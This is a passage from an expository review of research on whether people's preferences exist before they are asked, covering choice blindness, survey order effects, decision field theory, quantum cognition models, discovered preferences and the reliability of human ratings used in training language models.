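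Someone who picked at random from three ovens would contradict their ratings about two-thirds of the time, so these students began close to random and became somewhat more consistent. They may have found out what they had wanted all along, or they may have settled on a rule and stuck to it. The later picks were also closer in time to the ratings, which alone could make the two agree more.

Confidence was a poor guide to consistency in another of Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments, in which 84 students prepared in one of four ways for a series of choices between annoying sounds. Some practised on easy choices, in which one sound was plainly the better deal, and others on hard ones, in which they had to trade loudness against length and payment. Those who had practised on easy choices were more confident, but their choices matched their final ratings no better. Hoeffler and Ariely believe that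 the hard choices did more to stabilise preferences, although the groups' total numbers of contradictions did not differ significantly.

Making a choice can also temporarily change a preference. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, had 28 students rate features of a job, such as an office cubicle or a 35-minute commute, before they knew of any offers. The students then chose between a job with a short commute and a private office and one with better pay and holidays. Right after choosing, they rated the same features again. Their ratings rose for what the chosen job offered and fell for what the rejected job offered. A score for how far the ratings favoured the chosen job, on a scale from −5 to 5, rose from 0.41 to 0.95. A week later it had fallen to 0.10, which was not detectably different from the starting score in a sample of this size.

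In an experiment with 82 more students and a second pair of jobs, the shift disappeared within about fifteen minutes in three of the four groups. Simon and colleagues think that people temporarily inflate their preferences to get through a hard decision, which might explain why they sometimes don't wear a coat that seemed perfect in the shop. The students' early ratings already favoured the job they later chose, and deciding strengthened that preference. An algorithm could therefore have found a real but weak preference in the early ratings, but would have overestimated its strength if given only the ratings taken just after the choice.

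### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people will adopt an answer that was never theirs. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three trials per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed at once in only 13 per cent of these cases, or about a quarter counting those who later said they had suspected something. The rest explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the swapped face had. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

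Faces in photographs can look alike, so the group next tested tastes and smells in a supermarket. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues had 180 shoppers taste two jams and smell two teas, pick a favourite from each pair, then try the favourite again and explain the choice. Secret compartments in the jars let the researchers give shoppers the other product the second time. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

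People can also come to defend moral and political answers they never gave. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg used a paper survey with the original statements on a removable slip. When people turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the survey and exposed altered statements underneath, so that someone who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. Of 160 people, 69 per cent missed at least one of two such reversals, and many argued fluently for the view they had just rejected. For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall and colleagues surveyed people during a Swedish election campaign on the issues dividing the left and right coalitions, then altered their answers to place them in the opposite camp. People detected no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers, and 92 per cent accepted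 the altered overall score as their own.

Missing a switch does not prove that there was no preference. A shopper may like grapefruit jam, pay little attention to the second spoonful and be too polite to complain. It matters more whether the false choice affects what people choose next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) tested this by showing people the same pairs of faces a second time. After a switch, people more often picked the face they had originally rejected, and they also rated it more attractive when seeing it alone.

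The trick also avoids a problem with earlier experiments, in which people rated items, chose between two they had rated alike, and then rated the chosen one higher. Chen and Risen pointed out that this could happen even if nobody's preferences had changed, because a first rating is imprecise and the choice reveals which item the person liked more all along. In the face experiment, people had actually turned down the face they believed they had chosen, so a hidden liking for it cannot easily explain why their preferences shifted towards it. Some doubt remains, because people may overlook a switch mainly when they hardly cared which face they chose, and weak preferences change easily anyway.

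Strandberg and colleagues (2018) reduced that doubt in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They altered people's answers on political issues, then asked one group only to confirm the answers and another to give arguments for them as well. People corrected about half of the alterations. Both groups' attitudes had moved towards the false answers later in the session and a week afterwards, and those who had given arguments had moved considerably further. This change outlasted the one in the job experiments, where students drifted back, perhaps because they had no need to defend their choices afterwards.

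### Two explanations for a consistent record

A person who gives the same answer twice may have consulted the same preference both times, or may have made up an answer the first time and then remembered it or the reasons they gave for it. The record looks the same either way. Remembered answers can even pass economists' tests of rationality, as Ariely and colleagues point out, because someone who recalls every past choice and keeps new ones in line with them will never make circular choices. Such a person could not become a money pump, however arbitrary the first choice was. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that orderly behavior across a whole market is even weaker evidence of stable preferences, because shoppers who spent their budgets at random would still buy less of whatever became more expensive.

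A predictor's accuracy on someone's later answers is therefore weak evidence about their preferences before the first answer. In the experiment with the short sounds, people asked on average about 2.3 times as much for a minute of noise as for ten seconds. An algorithm could multiply Ana's price for ten seconds by 2.3 and come close to her price for a minute. It would do this about equally well whether the screen had shown her 10 cents or 50, so its success would not reveal that the screen had affected both prices. Similarly, people who give a film the same rating twice may not have held that opinion before the first rating.

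To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to randomly vary what comes before the first answer and see whether the later answers differ. The experiments with the digits, the order of the sounds and the switched photographs did this. Where the later answers differ, as with the sounds, some of what the algorithm predicts began with the experiment. Before Ana arrived, the algorithm could forecast that a minute of the noise would cost a little more than twice as much as ten seconds. To forecast the price in cents, it would also need information about what the screen would show her, and in some cases the screen might show the algorithm's own prediction.

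## How an answer is assembled from what comes to mind

Experiments with anchors and switched photographs show that what happens before a question can change the answer, but they show little about how a person gets from the question to the answer. Several models describe that step. Most begin with a store of memories, feelings and beliefs, and specify how a person turns part of it into a reply. The models differ on whether the person had an answer before being asked.

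### Ten considerations, three in mind

In 1980, American interviewers asked the same people twice, six months apart, how hard the United States should try to get along with Russia. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30 per cent would have done so by chance. The political scientist Philip Converse had argued that many people whose answers change have no real view. Others held that people have a stable view that surveys measure badly. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed instead that most people hold several conflicting views at once.

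They call a reason for favouring one side of an issue a consideration, and assume that most people have considerations on both sides of most issues. A question brings some of these to mind, partly by chance, though recently used ones are more likely to come up. The person then averages whatever has come to mind and picks the reply that fits the average.

Suppose Ana's town plans a tram line, and she has ten considerations about it, six in favour (such as cleaner air) and four against (such as the cost to taxpayers). A pollster asks whether she supports the tram, and three of the ten come to mind. If each is equally likely to occur to her and they all count equally, there are 120 possible sets of three, and at least two considerations favour the tram in 80 of them. So she says yes two times in three. If the pollster asks again months later and three considerations come to mind afresh, she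 has about a 56 per cent chance of giving the same answer, even though her ten considerations have not changed.

Now suppose the pollster asks about "the tram line, which local taxes will pay for". Ana already knew about the taxes, but the wording guarantees that the cost is one of the three things she thinks of. She says yes only if the other two both favour the tram, which happens in 15 of 36 cases, or 42 per cent, so she is now more likely to say no than yes.

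Zaller and Feldman looked for such considerations in interviews with 457 Americans in May 1987, 360 of whom they interviewed again in June. The questions concerned job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Just after answering, some people reported what they had been thinking. Others discussed the main ideas in each question before answering it, and about three-quarters of them showed some conflict on each issue. What people said after answering correlated with their answers at about 0.70. That figure may overstate the support for the theory, since people readily make up reasons for answers they have already given, and even for answers they never gave. The correlation was about 0.40 when people talked first, although Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the difference to errors in classifying the remarks.

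One teacher wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention education. The teacher showed no sign of doubt in either interview. This was typical. People can be divided on an issue without noticing it, so conflict among the reasons they gave in a single interview hardly predicted whether their answer would change, while conflict between the reasons they gave in the two interviews did.

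The theory also explains why earlier questions affect later answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37 per cent of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States, but 73 per cent did when interviewers had first asked them whether Russia should let American reporters in. Tourangeau and colleagues found that earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue they considered important, and did not shift other people's answers. Someone whose considerations all point the same way will give the same answer whichever ones come to mind.

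One failed prediction was that people give steadier answers when they think longer, because more considerations come to mind. With five considerations in mind instead of three, for example, Ana would say yes 74 per cent of the time. But people who discussed a question before answering gave no steadier answers from May to June than people who answered straight away, and the less politically informed among them gave less steady ones. The comparison was flawed, because only the people who answered straight away could easily opt out by saying they had no interest in the issue. Still, the psychologist Timothy Wilson had found something similar in experiments. He argued that when people have to give reasons, they think of what is easy to put into words and neglect their feelings. If so, extra thought changes the bias in their sample of considerations as well as its size.

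People do not always construct an answer from scratch. They may keep a running judgment, update it as they learn more, and recall it when asked. Zaller and Feldman accepted that people may judge politicians this way, but knew of no evidence that they judge policies this way. Zaller later wrote, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, that the sampling model remains sound but that he had understated the force of opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape and citizens may be unable to put into words.

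### What owners ask themselves first

The order in which thoughts come to mind also matters, according to query theory, a model that Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan presented in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007). They wanted to explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, people who had been given a mug wanted about $7 to sell it, while others would pay only about $3 for one. The usual explanation is loss aversion, meaning that people feel the loss of a mug more strongly than the gain of one.

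According to query theory, people work out a value by asking themselves a series of questions and recalling answers from memory. A mug's owner first recalls reasons to keep it, then reasons to prefer the money. Someone choosing between a mug and money does the reverse. Recalling answers to one question makes it harder to recall answers to the next, so people recall more of the reasons they look for first.

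Johnson, Häubl and Keinan had people list their thoughts while valuing a mug. Owners and choosers thought of different things in a different order, and the lists predicted the values they gave. When the researchers had owners begin with reasons to take the money, and choosers with reasons to have the mug, the gap between their valuations disappeared. Changing the order could also create a similar gap among people who did not own a mug.

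Because the researchers imposed the order, the experiment shows that order affects people's prices, but not that it is the only cause. In *Choice by value encoding and value construction*, Willemsen, Böckenholt and Johnson analysed data on how people search for information as they decide. They concluded that people give losses extra weight from the start, and that this biases their later comparisons.

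### Adding up thoughts until one side wins

Neither model specifies when a person stops thinking. In decision field theory, a mathematical model that the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, people keep thinking until they favour one option strongly enough. Busemeyer and Johnson (2003), in *Computational models of decision making*, give this rule for updating a preference from one moment to the next:

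Pᵢ(t + h) = s·Pᵢ(t) + vᵢ(t + h) − Σ sᵢₖ·Pₖ(t)

Here Pᵢ(t) is the strength of a person's preference for option i at time t, and h is a short interval. The number s sets how much of the earlier preference carries over. The term vᵢ is how much better or worse option i looks than the alternatives, given what the person is thinking about at that moment. The last term subtracts a share of the preference for each rival option k, with a larger share for rivals that resemble option i. The person chooses the first option whose preference reaches a threshold.

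In a simplified version, Ana carries over all of her earlier preference and there is no rival term. At each moment one of her ten considerations about the tram comes to mind at random, and the same one can come up again. It adds one point if it favours the tram and subtracts one if it doesn't. She says yes when the total reaches the threshold and no when it falls equally far below zero.

| Threshold | Chance that Ana says yes | Average number of thoughts |
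|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 69% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 77% | 8.1 |
| 5 | 88% | 19.2 |

The same considerations therefore determine both how likely each choice is and how long it takes. People set a high threshold for important decisions and a low one when they are in a hurry. Decisions also take longer when the considerations are closely balanced. At a threshold of three, Ana would need nine thoughts on average if her considerations were split five to five, but fewer than four if nine to one. This fits the finding that people take longer over the choices involved in preference reversals.

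Hurrying can also reverse a choice. In a study by Svenson and Edland, people with little time more often chose the flat with the lower rent, while people with more time preferred more expensive flats with other advantages. Busemeyer and Diederich (2002), in *Survey of decision field theory*, explain such results by assuming that people consider the most important attribute first. If the cheaper flat is slightly better on rent and much worse on everything else, someone with a low threshold for deciding will choose it before considering the rest.

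In this theory, a person prices a gamble by comparing it with one candidate price after another. If they prefer the money, they lower the price a little, and if they prefer the gamble, they raise it. They stop when they feel indifferent. Buyers start near the lowest possible price and sellers near the highest, and because each comparison is noisy, both often stop too early.

Birnbaum and Sutton found a reversal that this process can explain. One gamble paid $48 or $36 with equal chances, and the other paid $96 or nothing. On average, people set a higher buying price for the first gamble but a higher selling price for the second. Under the theory, the price of the first must lie between $36 and $48, so the starting point can't affect it much. The price of the second can lie anywhere from nothing to $96, so buyers' prices end up too low and sellers' too high. Busemeyer and Johnson reproduced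 the reversal using the same values and probabilities for both tasks.

Decision field theory explains the Las Vegas reversals much as Lichtenstein and Slovic did, because a seller who starts from a price near the prize and stops adjusting too early will overprice the long shot. The theory can keep the weight on each attribute the same and change only the procedure, whereas contingent weighting models change the weights.

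The rival term explains why an option that hardly anyone wants can affect a choice. Suppose people are evenly split between two options, and an experimenter adds a third that resembles one of them but is clearly worse. More people then choose the option it resembles. In the theory, preference for the poor option becomes negative, and subtracting a fraction of a negative number raises the preference for the similar option. The other option is too different to be affected much. The effect should grow as people think longer, and two experiments have found that it does. So more time does not always bring people closer to the choice they would have made without the third option.

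The theory has failures too. It implies that the choices people usually make are transitive, but some studies have found exceptions that Busemeyer and Diederich say it cannot account for. It also keeps a person's values fixed during a decision, whereas in a rival model called ECHO, an option that is ahead makes its own good points seem more important. Holyoak and Simon found such shifts when they asked people to rate the importance of attributes partway through a decision, and the students who chose between two jobs showed similar shifts afterwards.

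### Is Al Gore honest?

In a poll that David Moore reported in 2002, about 1,000 Americans answered separate questions about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half got the Clinton question first, and the rest got the Gore question first. These are the percentages among people who answered yes or no to both.

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0 | 56.3 |
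| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.7 | 19.9 |
| No to both | 28.9 | 21.3 |

When Gore's question came first, 76 per cent said yes, compared with about two-thirds when it came second. Clinton did better when his question came second.

Wang and Busemeyer (2013) modelled the effects of question order with the probability rules of quantum physics. The rules suit the problem because the order of two measurements can also affect the results in quantum physics. According to the review *Quantum Cognition*, researchers in this field borrow only the mathematics and do not assume that anything quantum happens in the brain.

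In the simplest version, Ana's state of mind is an arrow of length one on a sheet of paper. The question about Clinton has a yes direction and a no direction, at right angles. The probability that she says yes is the squared cosine of the angle between her arrow and the yes direction. Once she answers, her arrow turns to point in the direction of her answer. The question about Gore has its own pair of directions, turned, say, 30 degrees from Clinton's. Suppose Ana's arrow starts halfway between yes and no on Clinton, and 15 degrees from yes on Gore.

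If the pollster asks about Gore first, the respondent has a 93 per cent chance of saying yes. If the pollster asks about Clinton first, she is equally likely to say yes or no. After a yes on Clinton, her arrow is 30 degrees from yes on Gore, so she has a 75 per cent chance of saying yes to Gore. After a no, it is 60 degrees away, and the chance is 25 per cent. Asking about Clinton first therefore lowers her overall chance of saying yes to Gore from 93 to 50 per cent.

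On this model, Ana's state before the question gives only probabilities, and it is neither true that she trusts Clinton nor true that she doesn't. Answering makes her view of Clinton definite and her view of Gore less definite.

The model also makes a prediction. Write p(AyBn) for the probability that someone answers yes to question A and then no to question B. Then

p(AyBy) + p(AnBn) = p(ByAy) + p(BnAn)

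The share of people who give the same answer to both questions does not depend on the order. In Ana's case it is 75 per cent both ways, because it depends only on the 30 degrees between the two questions. Order also makes no difference to this share in versions with more dimensions. If A and B are the operations that project the arrow onto the two yes answers, the share in either order is the expected value of 1 − A − B + AB + BA, which stays the same when A and B are swapped.

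In the poll, the two sides of the equality come to 77.9 and 77.6 per cent. The equality is a demanding test because it has no numbers that can be adjusted to fit the data. In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (2014), Wang, Solloway and colleagues tested it on 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and two laboratory experiments, and found strong support for it.

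The equality had failed in an earlier poll about two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Joe Jackson, in which interviewers gave some background on each man. Wang and Busemeyer argued that it holds only if nothing except the previous answer changes a person's state. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that the background could count as part of the question, in which case the equality should still have held.

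### The same figures without quantum probability

If everyone had a yes or a no ready for each question and reported it, the order of the questions could not matter. But ordinary probability also allows for people who have a view and don't report it. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder showed in a 2018 paper in *Decision* that accounts based on ordinary probability can also satisfy the equality.

A simple account of this kind assumes that everyone has a definite view of both men, but that a third of people repeat their first answer when asked the second question, perhaps from haste or to seem consistent. The share giving the same answer twice is then one-third, plus two-thirds of the share who really view both men alike. This is the same in both orders, so the equality holds exactly. If 53.5 per cent of people trust Clinton, 76.2 per cent trust Gore, and two-thirds view both men alike, the account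 reproduces all eight percentages in the table to within 1.5 percentage points. These figures were chosen to fit the poll.

The poll also rules out the simple model of an arrow on paper. That model requires the chance of a yes to Gore after a yes to Clinton to equal the chance of a yes to Clinton after a yes to Gore, because the angle between the two yes answers is the same in either order. In the poll, these chances are 92 and 74 per cent. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) derives a set of such equations for the simplest quantum models and finds that most existing data violate them. Models with more dimensions do not have to satisfy these equations.

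Quantum models have a harder problem when a pollster asks about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again. If Ana says yes to both men, her arrow ends up 30 degrees from yes on Clinton, so the model predicts that she will change her answer about Clinton a quarter of the time. Real people usually repeat themselves. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* shows that the conventional quantum formalism cannot combine order effects with this kind of repetition. *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling* (2023) describes how Ozawa and Khrennikov solve this with a broader class of quantum measurements, which allows order effects, repeated answers and the equality together. However, the equality no longer follows automatically in this class, which weakens the original argument that it is a sign of quantum structure.

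### Something stable, but not always an answer

Each of these models combines something stable with a process that depends on the situation. In the sampling model, Ana's ten considerations are stable, and the wording affects which three come to mind. In query theory, what she remembers about mugs can stay the same while ownership changes the order in which she recalls it. Decision field theory keeps her values fixed and varies her attention, her threshold and her starting point. Quantum models keep the least fixed, because answering changes the person's state, but the relation between the two questions stays the same.

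The models differ on whether an answer exists before the question is asked. In the model where some people repeat their first answer, everyone already has a view of Gore, even if their answer to the second question doesn't show it. Zaller and Feldman deny that most people have a "true attitude" on most issues, but in their model people have a balance of considerations around which their answers vary. Busemeyer and Johnson think it may be too early to conclude that people make up new values for every task, because a complex process could make stable values look inconsistent. Wang told Inside Science that opinions on complex issues are "cobbled together depending on the immediate situation".

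Order effects in surveys cannot settle this disagreement, since accounts that assume people have a prior answer and accounts that don't reproduce the same percentages. If the sampling model is right, an algorithm with a record of Ana's past remarks could learn that her considerations about the tram are split six to four in favor. She might not know this herself, since she has only three of them in mind when she answers. But if the algorithm always predicted yes, it would be right about only two-thirds of her answers to the neutral question. An algorithm that didn't know about the split, but had seen how hundreds of similar people answered the version that mentions taxes, could do better on that version by predicting no.

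## Evidence that some preferences exist before the question

Each model of how people assemble an answer includes something in the person that stays the same across questions. Some researchers think this stable part often amounts to a preference, and that decades of clever experiments have made such preferences look rarer than they are.

### Liking something before the first taste

Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that wording and context affect choices, but objects that much of the evidence comes from questions few people could answer in absolute terms. Someone may be unable to say what ten minutes of screaming over headphones is worth in dollars, yet know that ten minutes are worse than five. People asked such questions look for a comparison, and the experimenter has usually supplied one, as an anchor or a third option. Simonson adds that some famous demonstrations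 used unusual tasks, which may have helped produce the effects, and that researchers drew sweeping conclusions from them.

If he is right, people who know the usual range of values should be harder to sway. Carlson and Bond (2006) showed people the levels of each attribute before they chose. For a microwave oven, these might be the range of prices on sale. Context then influenced their choices less. Letting people list the levels themselves had a similar effect.

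Simonson calls the stable part an inherent preference, a disposition that lasts a long time and exists even before anything has tested it. On this view, how much Ana will like liquorice or chilli is largely fixed before she first tries it. Context can hide the disposition, which has the most influence when she experiences the thing itself, for example by lying on the pillow instead of reading its label. Even experience may not reveal it, since Hall and colleagues tricked shoppers into praising the wrong jam moments after they had tasted both.

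In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) prefer to speak of dispositions towards general qualities such as sweetness, comfort or speed. A child who has never eaten chocolate can have a disposition towards sweet food, which becomes a preference for chocolate over broccoli once the child has tasted both. Someone may always have wanted a faster computer but work out only in the shop how much a faster processor matters to them compared with more processor cores.

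Kivetz and colleagues also point out that some evidence for construction depends on preferences people already have. Adding a poor third option can make people more likely to choose the option it resembles only if they recognise that the third option is worse, so they must already prefer, say, more power to less at the same price.

A formula that Tversky and Simonson proposed in 1993 combines the two influences:

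V(x, S) = v(x) + θ·g(x, S)

Here v(x) is the value of option x to the person in any context, g(x, S) is how much the other options in the set S raise or lower the value of x, and θ is the weight on g. Suppose oven A is worth 10 to Ana and oven B is worth 9, and including a poor copy of B adds 3 to g for B and nothing to g for A. If θ is 0.2, B rises to 9.6 and Ana still buys A. If θ is 0.5, B rises to 10.5 and she buys B, although v is still higher for A. An algorithm with data on her choices from many different sets could in principle estimate v and θ separately.

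### Stable answers that people work out each time

Bettman, Luce and Payne, who had done much of the work on construction, replied to Simonson in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They find his notion of an inherent preference unclear, and argue that earlier research had already acknowledged stable preferences and that construction does not rule them out. For example, Ana may have no stored opinion of a flat but reach the same verdict whenever she sees it because she always checks the rent and the light, just as someone who doesn't remember 17 times 24 gets 408 every time they work it out correctly. Bettman, Luce and Payne would rather study the conditions that make answers stable than look for a special class of preferences.

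They also question whether experience reveals a preference unaffected by context. Context can affect how much people enjoy a thing as well as what they expect to enjoy. Liquorice may taste different after a bitter coffee than after a peach, and neither occasion obviously shows what Ana really thinks of it.

Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is hard to test whether a particular choice came from a disposition or from the surroundings. A shopper who falls for a pillow may have had a dormant liking for it, or the display may have had an effect that nobody noticed. A single choice can't separate these explanations, but repeated choices can help. Simon and colleagues found that people's ratings shifted after they chose between jobs, but the shift soon faded. When people did a similar task six to eight weeks later, their preferences had returned to near the original levels, then shifted again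 to support their second choice, whichever option that was. This suggests that preferences have a resting level that deciding disturbs for a while.

Some constructed preferences last longer. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* describes mixed findings on whether a preference formed in one context carries over to later choices, including reports of effects that lasted for years.

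### Discovering what one wants

The economist Charles Plott, who with David Grether had failed to make preference reversals disappear, later proposed an explanation that keeps most of economic theory intact. His discovered preference hypothesis, set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), holds that people have coherent preferences but don't know them at first. They learn what they want through reflection and practice, much as they learn facts about their surroundings. On this view, inconsistent answers are beginners' mistakes, and should become rarer as people gain experience and have good reason to get things right.

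*Preference Discovery* models mathematically how people discover their preferences and tests the model in an online experiment. It gives the example of one of its authors, who had long assumed that she wouldn't like celeriac, then tried it and found that she did. If she had kept avoiding it, she would never have found out. People can therefore have a preference that they never discover.

Some laboratory evidence supports Plott. In a pair of problems by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million in the first problem and the chance of $5 million in the second. The second problem is the first with an 89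 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so these choices violate independence. Van de Kuilen and Wakker found in 2006 that repeating such choices made violations rarer only when people saw how each gamble turned out.

A later experiment with 62 people measured how much weight they gave to different probabilities. People typically give small chances too much weight. The participants' weights moved closer to the actual probabilities when they made repeated choices and saw the results immediately, but not when they didn't see immediate results.

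Both experiments show that feedback makes choices more orderly, as Plott predicted. They are weaker evidence that people discovered a preference, because watching gambles play out also teaches people what a 10 per cent chance is like. That knowledge about gambles could make choices more orderly even in someone with no settled taste for risk. Braga and Starmer draw a similar distinction between learning how a market works and learning what one values.

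### Markets that teach people the price

*Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, offers another explanation for orderly market behaviour, called the shaping hypothesis. Traders may adjust what they are willing to pay or accept towards the prices they see, whether or not those prices have anything to do with their own tastes. Their answers would then become more alike and more consistent, and an economist could mistake this for traders discovering preferences they already had.

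The two explanations are hard to separate because they often predict the same change. Suppose a lottery ticket is worth £6 to Ana but she asks £8 for it. If the market price is £7, she doesn't sell and misses a gain of £1. A sensible trader would learn from this to ask less. But Ana would also ask less if she were copying the market price, since £7 is below £8.

Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, noticed that the market doesn't always correct a mistake. Suppose Ana asks £8 for a ticket that is really worth £6 to her. If the price is £9, she sells for £9, as she would have done had she asked £6. If it is £5, she keeps the ticket, which is also right. She learns that £8 was too much only when the price falls between £6 and £8. When the price is far outside that range, any movement of her asking price towards it must be the market shaping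 her preference.

In the experiment, 204 students in 18 sessions took part in three auctions of eight rounds each, selling lottery tickets in groups of five or seven. The middle asking price in each group became the market price, and students who had asked for less sold at that price. Because everyone could see the prizes and the odds, and nobody could trade the tickets elsewhere, the price gave a student no useful information about what a ticket was worth to them. In one part, before trading began, the researchers influenced what price students expected. In another, they arranged for some students to trade repeatedly at very good prices, or to be repeatedly unable to sell because prices were very poor, so that the market gave them no reason to change their asking prices.

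Both methods pulled asking prices towards the irrelevant figures. When the researchers then exposed the same traders to prices that did penalize mistakes, the effect sometimes shrank but never disappeared, and in some circumstances further trading strengthened it. Isoni and colleagues nevertheless call the idea that preferences are completely malleable "too extreme". They think traders have underlying preferences of some form, which outside influences can shift for a long time.

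Other experiments also give Plott only partial support. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) controlled for factors that earlier studies had neglected. They confirmed that the gap between buying and selling prices shrinks in repeated markets, but found that preference reversals do not. This conflicts with the earlier auctions in which reversals stopped running mainly in one direction. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) examined whether bidders in repeated auctions drift towards prices they have already seen. New anomalies should not appear if people in markets only uncover coherent preferences.

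### Does anyone have an attitude to risk?

Researchers have studied people's willingness to take risks more thoroughly than almost any other preference. They ask people how willing they are to take risks in general, ask how often they smoke or gamble, or have them choose between lotteries for real money. If each person has one settled attitude to risk, these measures should roughly agree, and should still agree years later.

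In 2017 Frey, Pedroni and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* on 1,507 adults who had completed 39 measures of risk-taking. Of these, 109 repeated the measures six months later. People's ratings of their own willingness to take risks correlated only weakly with their choices in the money tasks. But those ratings shared a common factor, which also extended to real activities such as smoking and was very stable over the six months.

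A much larger analysis by Bagaïni, Mata and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, covered 358 measures and 579,114 respondents in 57 samples. Again, people's self-descriptions and reports of their habits were more stable over time than their choices in behavioural tasks, although this varied with age and the kind of risk. The measures agreed only weakly with one another, and the researchers doubt that all of them capture the same thing.

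Part of the disagreement is probably noise, which limits how strongly two measures of the same trait can correlate. If one measure has a reliability of 0.8 and the other 0.4, the highest expected correlation between them is the square root of 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.57.

Nick Chater, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, two of whom had run the experiments with switched photographs, argued in 2011 that risk attitude does not exist. The low agreement between measures partly supports them, since no single number seems to determine both how Ana drives and which lottery she picks. Their claim fits less well with self-descriptions that stay stable for months or years and correlate with behaviour outside the laboratory. Ana might call herself cautious every year because she remembers never having gambled. Even then, an algorithm that predicted her self-description would be right about something that was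 true before this year's survey, though that would be little help in predicting which lottery she will choose.

### Opinions that come and go

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's answers in one interview were only weakly correlated with their answers in another, and the correlation was about as weak over four years as over two. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the correlation should have weakened with time. Converse concluded that on some issues, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, a minority had firm opinions and everyone else answered more or less at random. An answer from someone who has no view is called a non-attitude.

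Christopher Achen disagreed with Converse in 1975, arguing that people's opinions were quite stable and that vague questions made their answers unreliable. This explains Converse's pattern just as well, because a vague question adds the same amount of error however much time passes between surveys.

A made-up example shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. In the first version, 36 per cent of people have a firm view, split evenly between yes and no, and the rest toss a coin each time they are asked. In the second, half the people lean towards yes and say yes 80 per cent of the time, and the other half lean equally strongly towards no.

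| Share giving the same answer in | Firm views and coin-tossers | Everyone leans |
|---|---|---|
| Two interviews | 68% | 68% |
| Three interviews | 52% | 52% |
| Four interviews | 44% | 41% |

Each possible sequence of three answers is as common in one version as in the other, so three interviews could not distinguish the versions, and a fourth would do so only slightly. But a perfect algorithm would be right about only 68 per cent of answers in the first version, because nobody can predict what a coin-tosser will say. In the second, there is a fact about which way each person leans, and an algorithm that used it would be right about 80 per cent of answers.

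Asking several questions on the same subject distinguishes people who hold an opinion from people who answer at random better than repeating one question does, because errors tend to cancel out when researchers average the answers. Over ten questions, the average will show whether someone leans towards government action, while random answers will average out near the middle. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder did this in 2008 and found that Americans' averaged positions were much more stable than their answers to single questions. This suggests that many people whom Converse would have counted as having no opinion do have one, at least about the general subject.

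### Rating the same greeting three times

Researchers now face Converse's problem with the people who help train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's replies, a second model learns to predict those scores, and developers adjust the language model to earn high predicted scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers have worked hard on combining people's ratings but neglected to check whether the ratings express preferences at all, and they propose four tests.

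| Consistency | What researchers compare | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Over time | Ratings of the same item on different occasions | A non-attitude |
| Across framings | Ratings of two wordings with the same meaning | A constructed preference |
| Across orders | Ratings of the same options in a different order | Careless answering or anchoring |
| Across items | Ratings of different items that concern the same value | No coherent position, or a real view that is not yet firm |

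Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to existing data. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a model were. On a 100-point scale, two ratings count as consistent if they differ by less than about 15 points. The same person's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 from PluriHarms (35.7 per cent).

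The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs one counts. As a check, Ghafouri and colleagues analysed a wider pool of about 44,000 pairs and got 55 per cent. However, the model's two replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, so in the other 71 the person may have had a good reason to score them differently.

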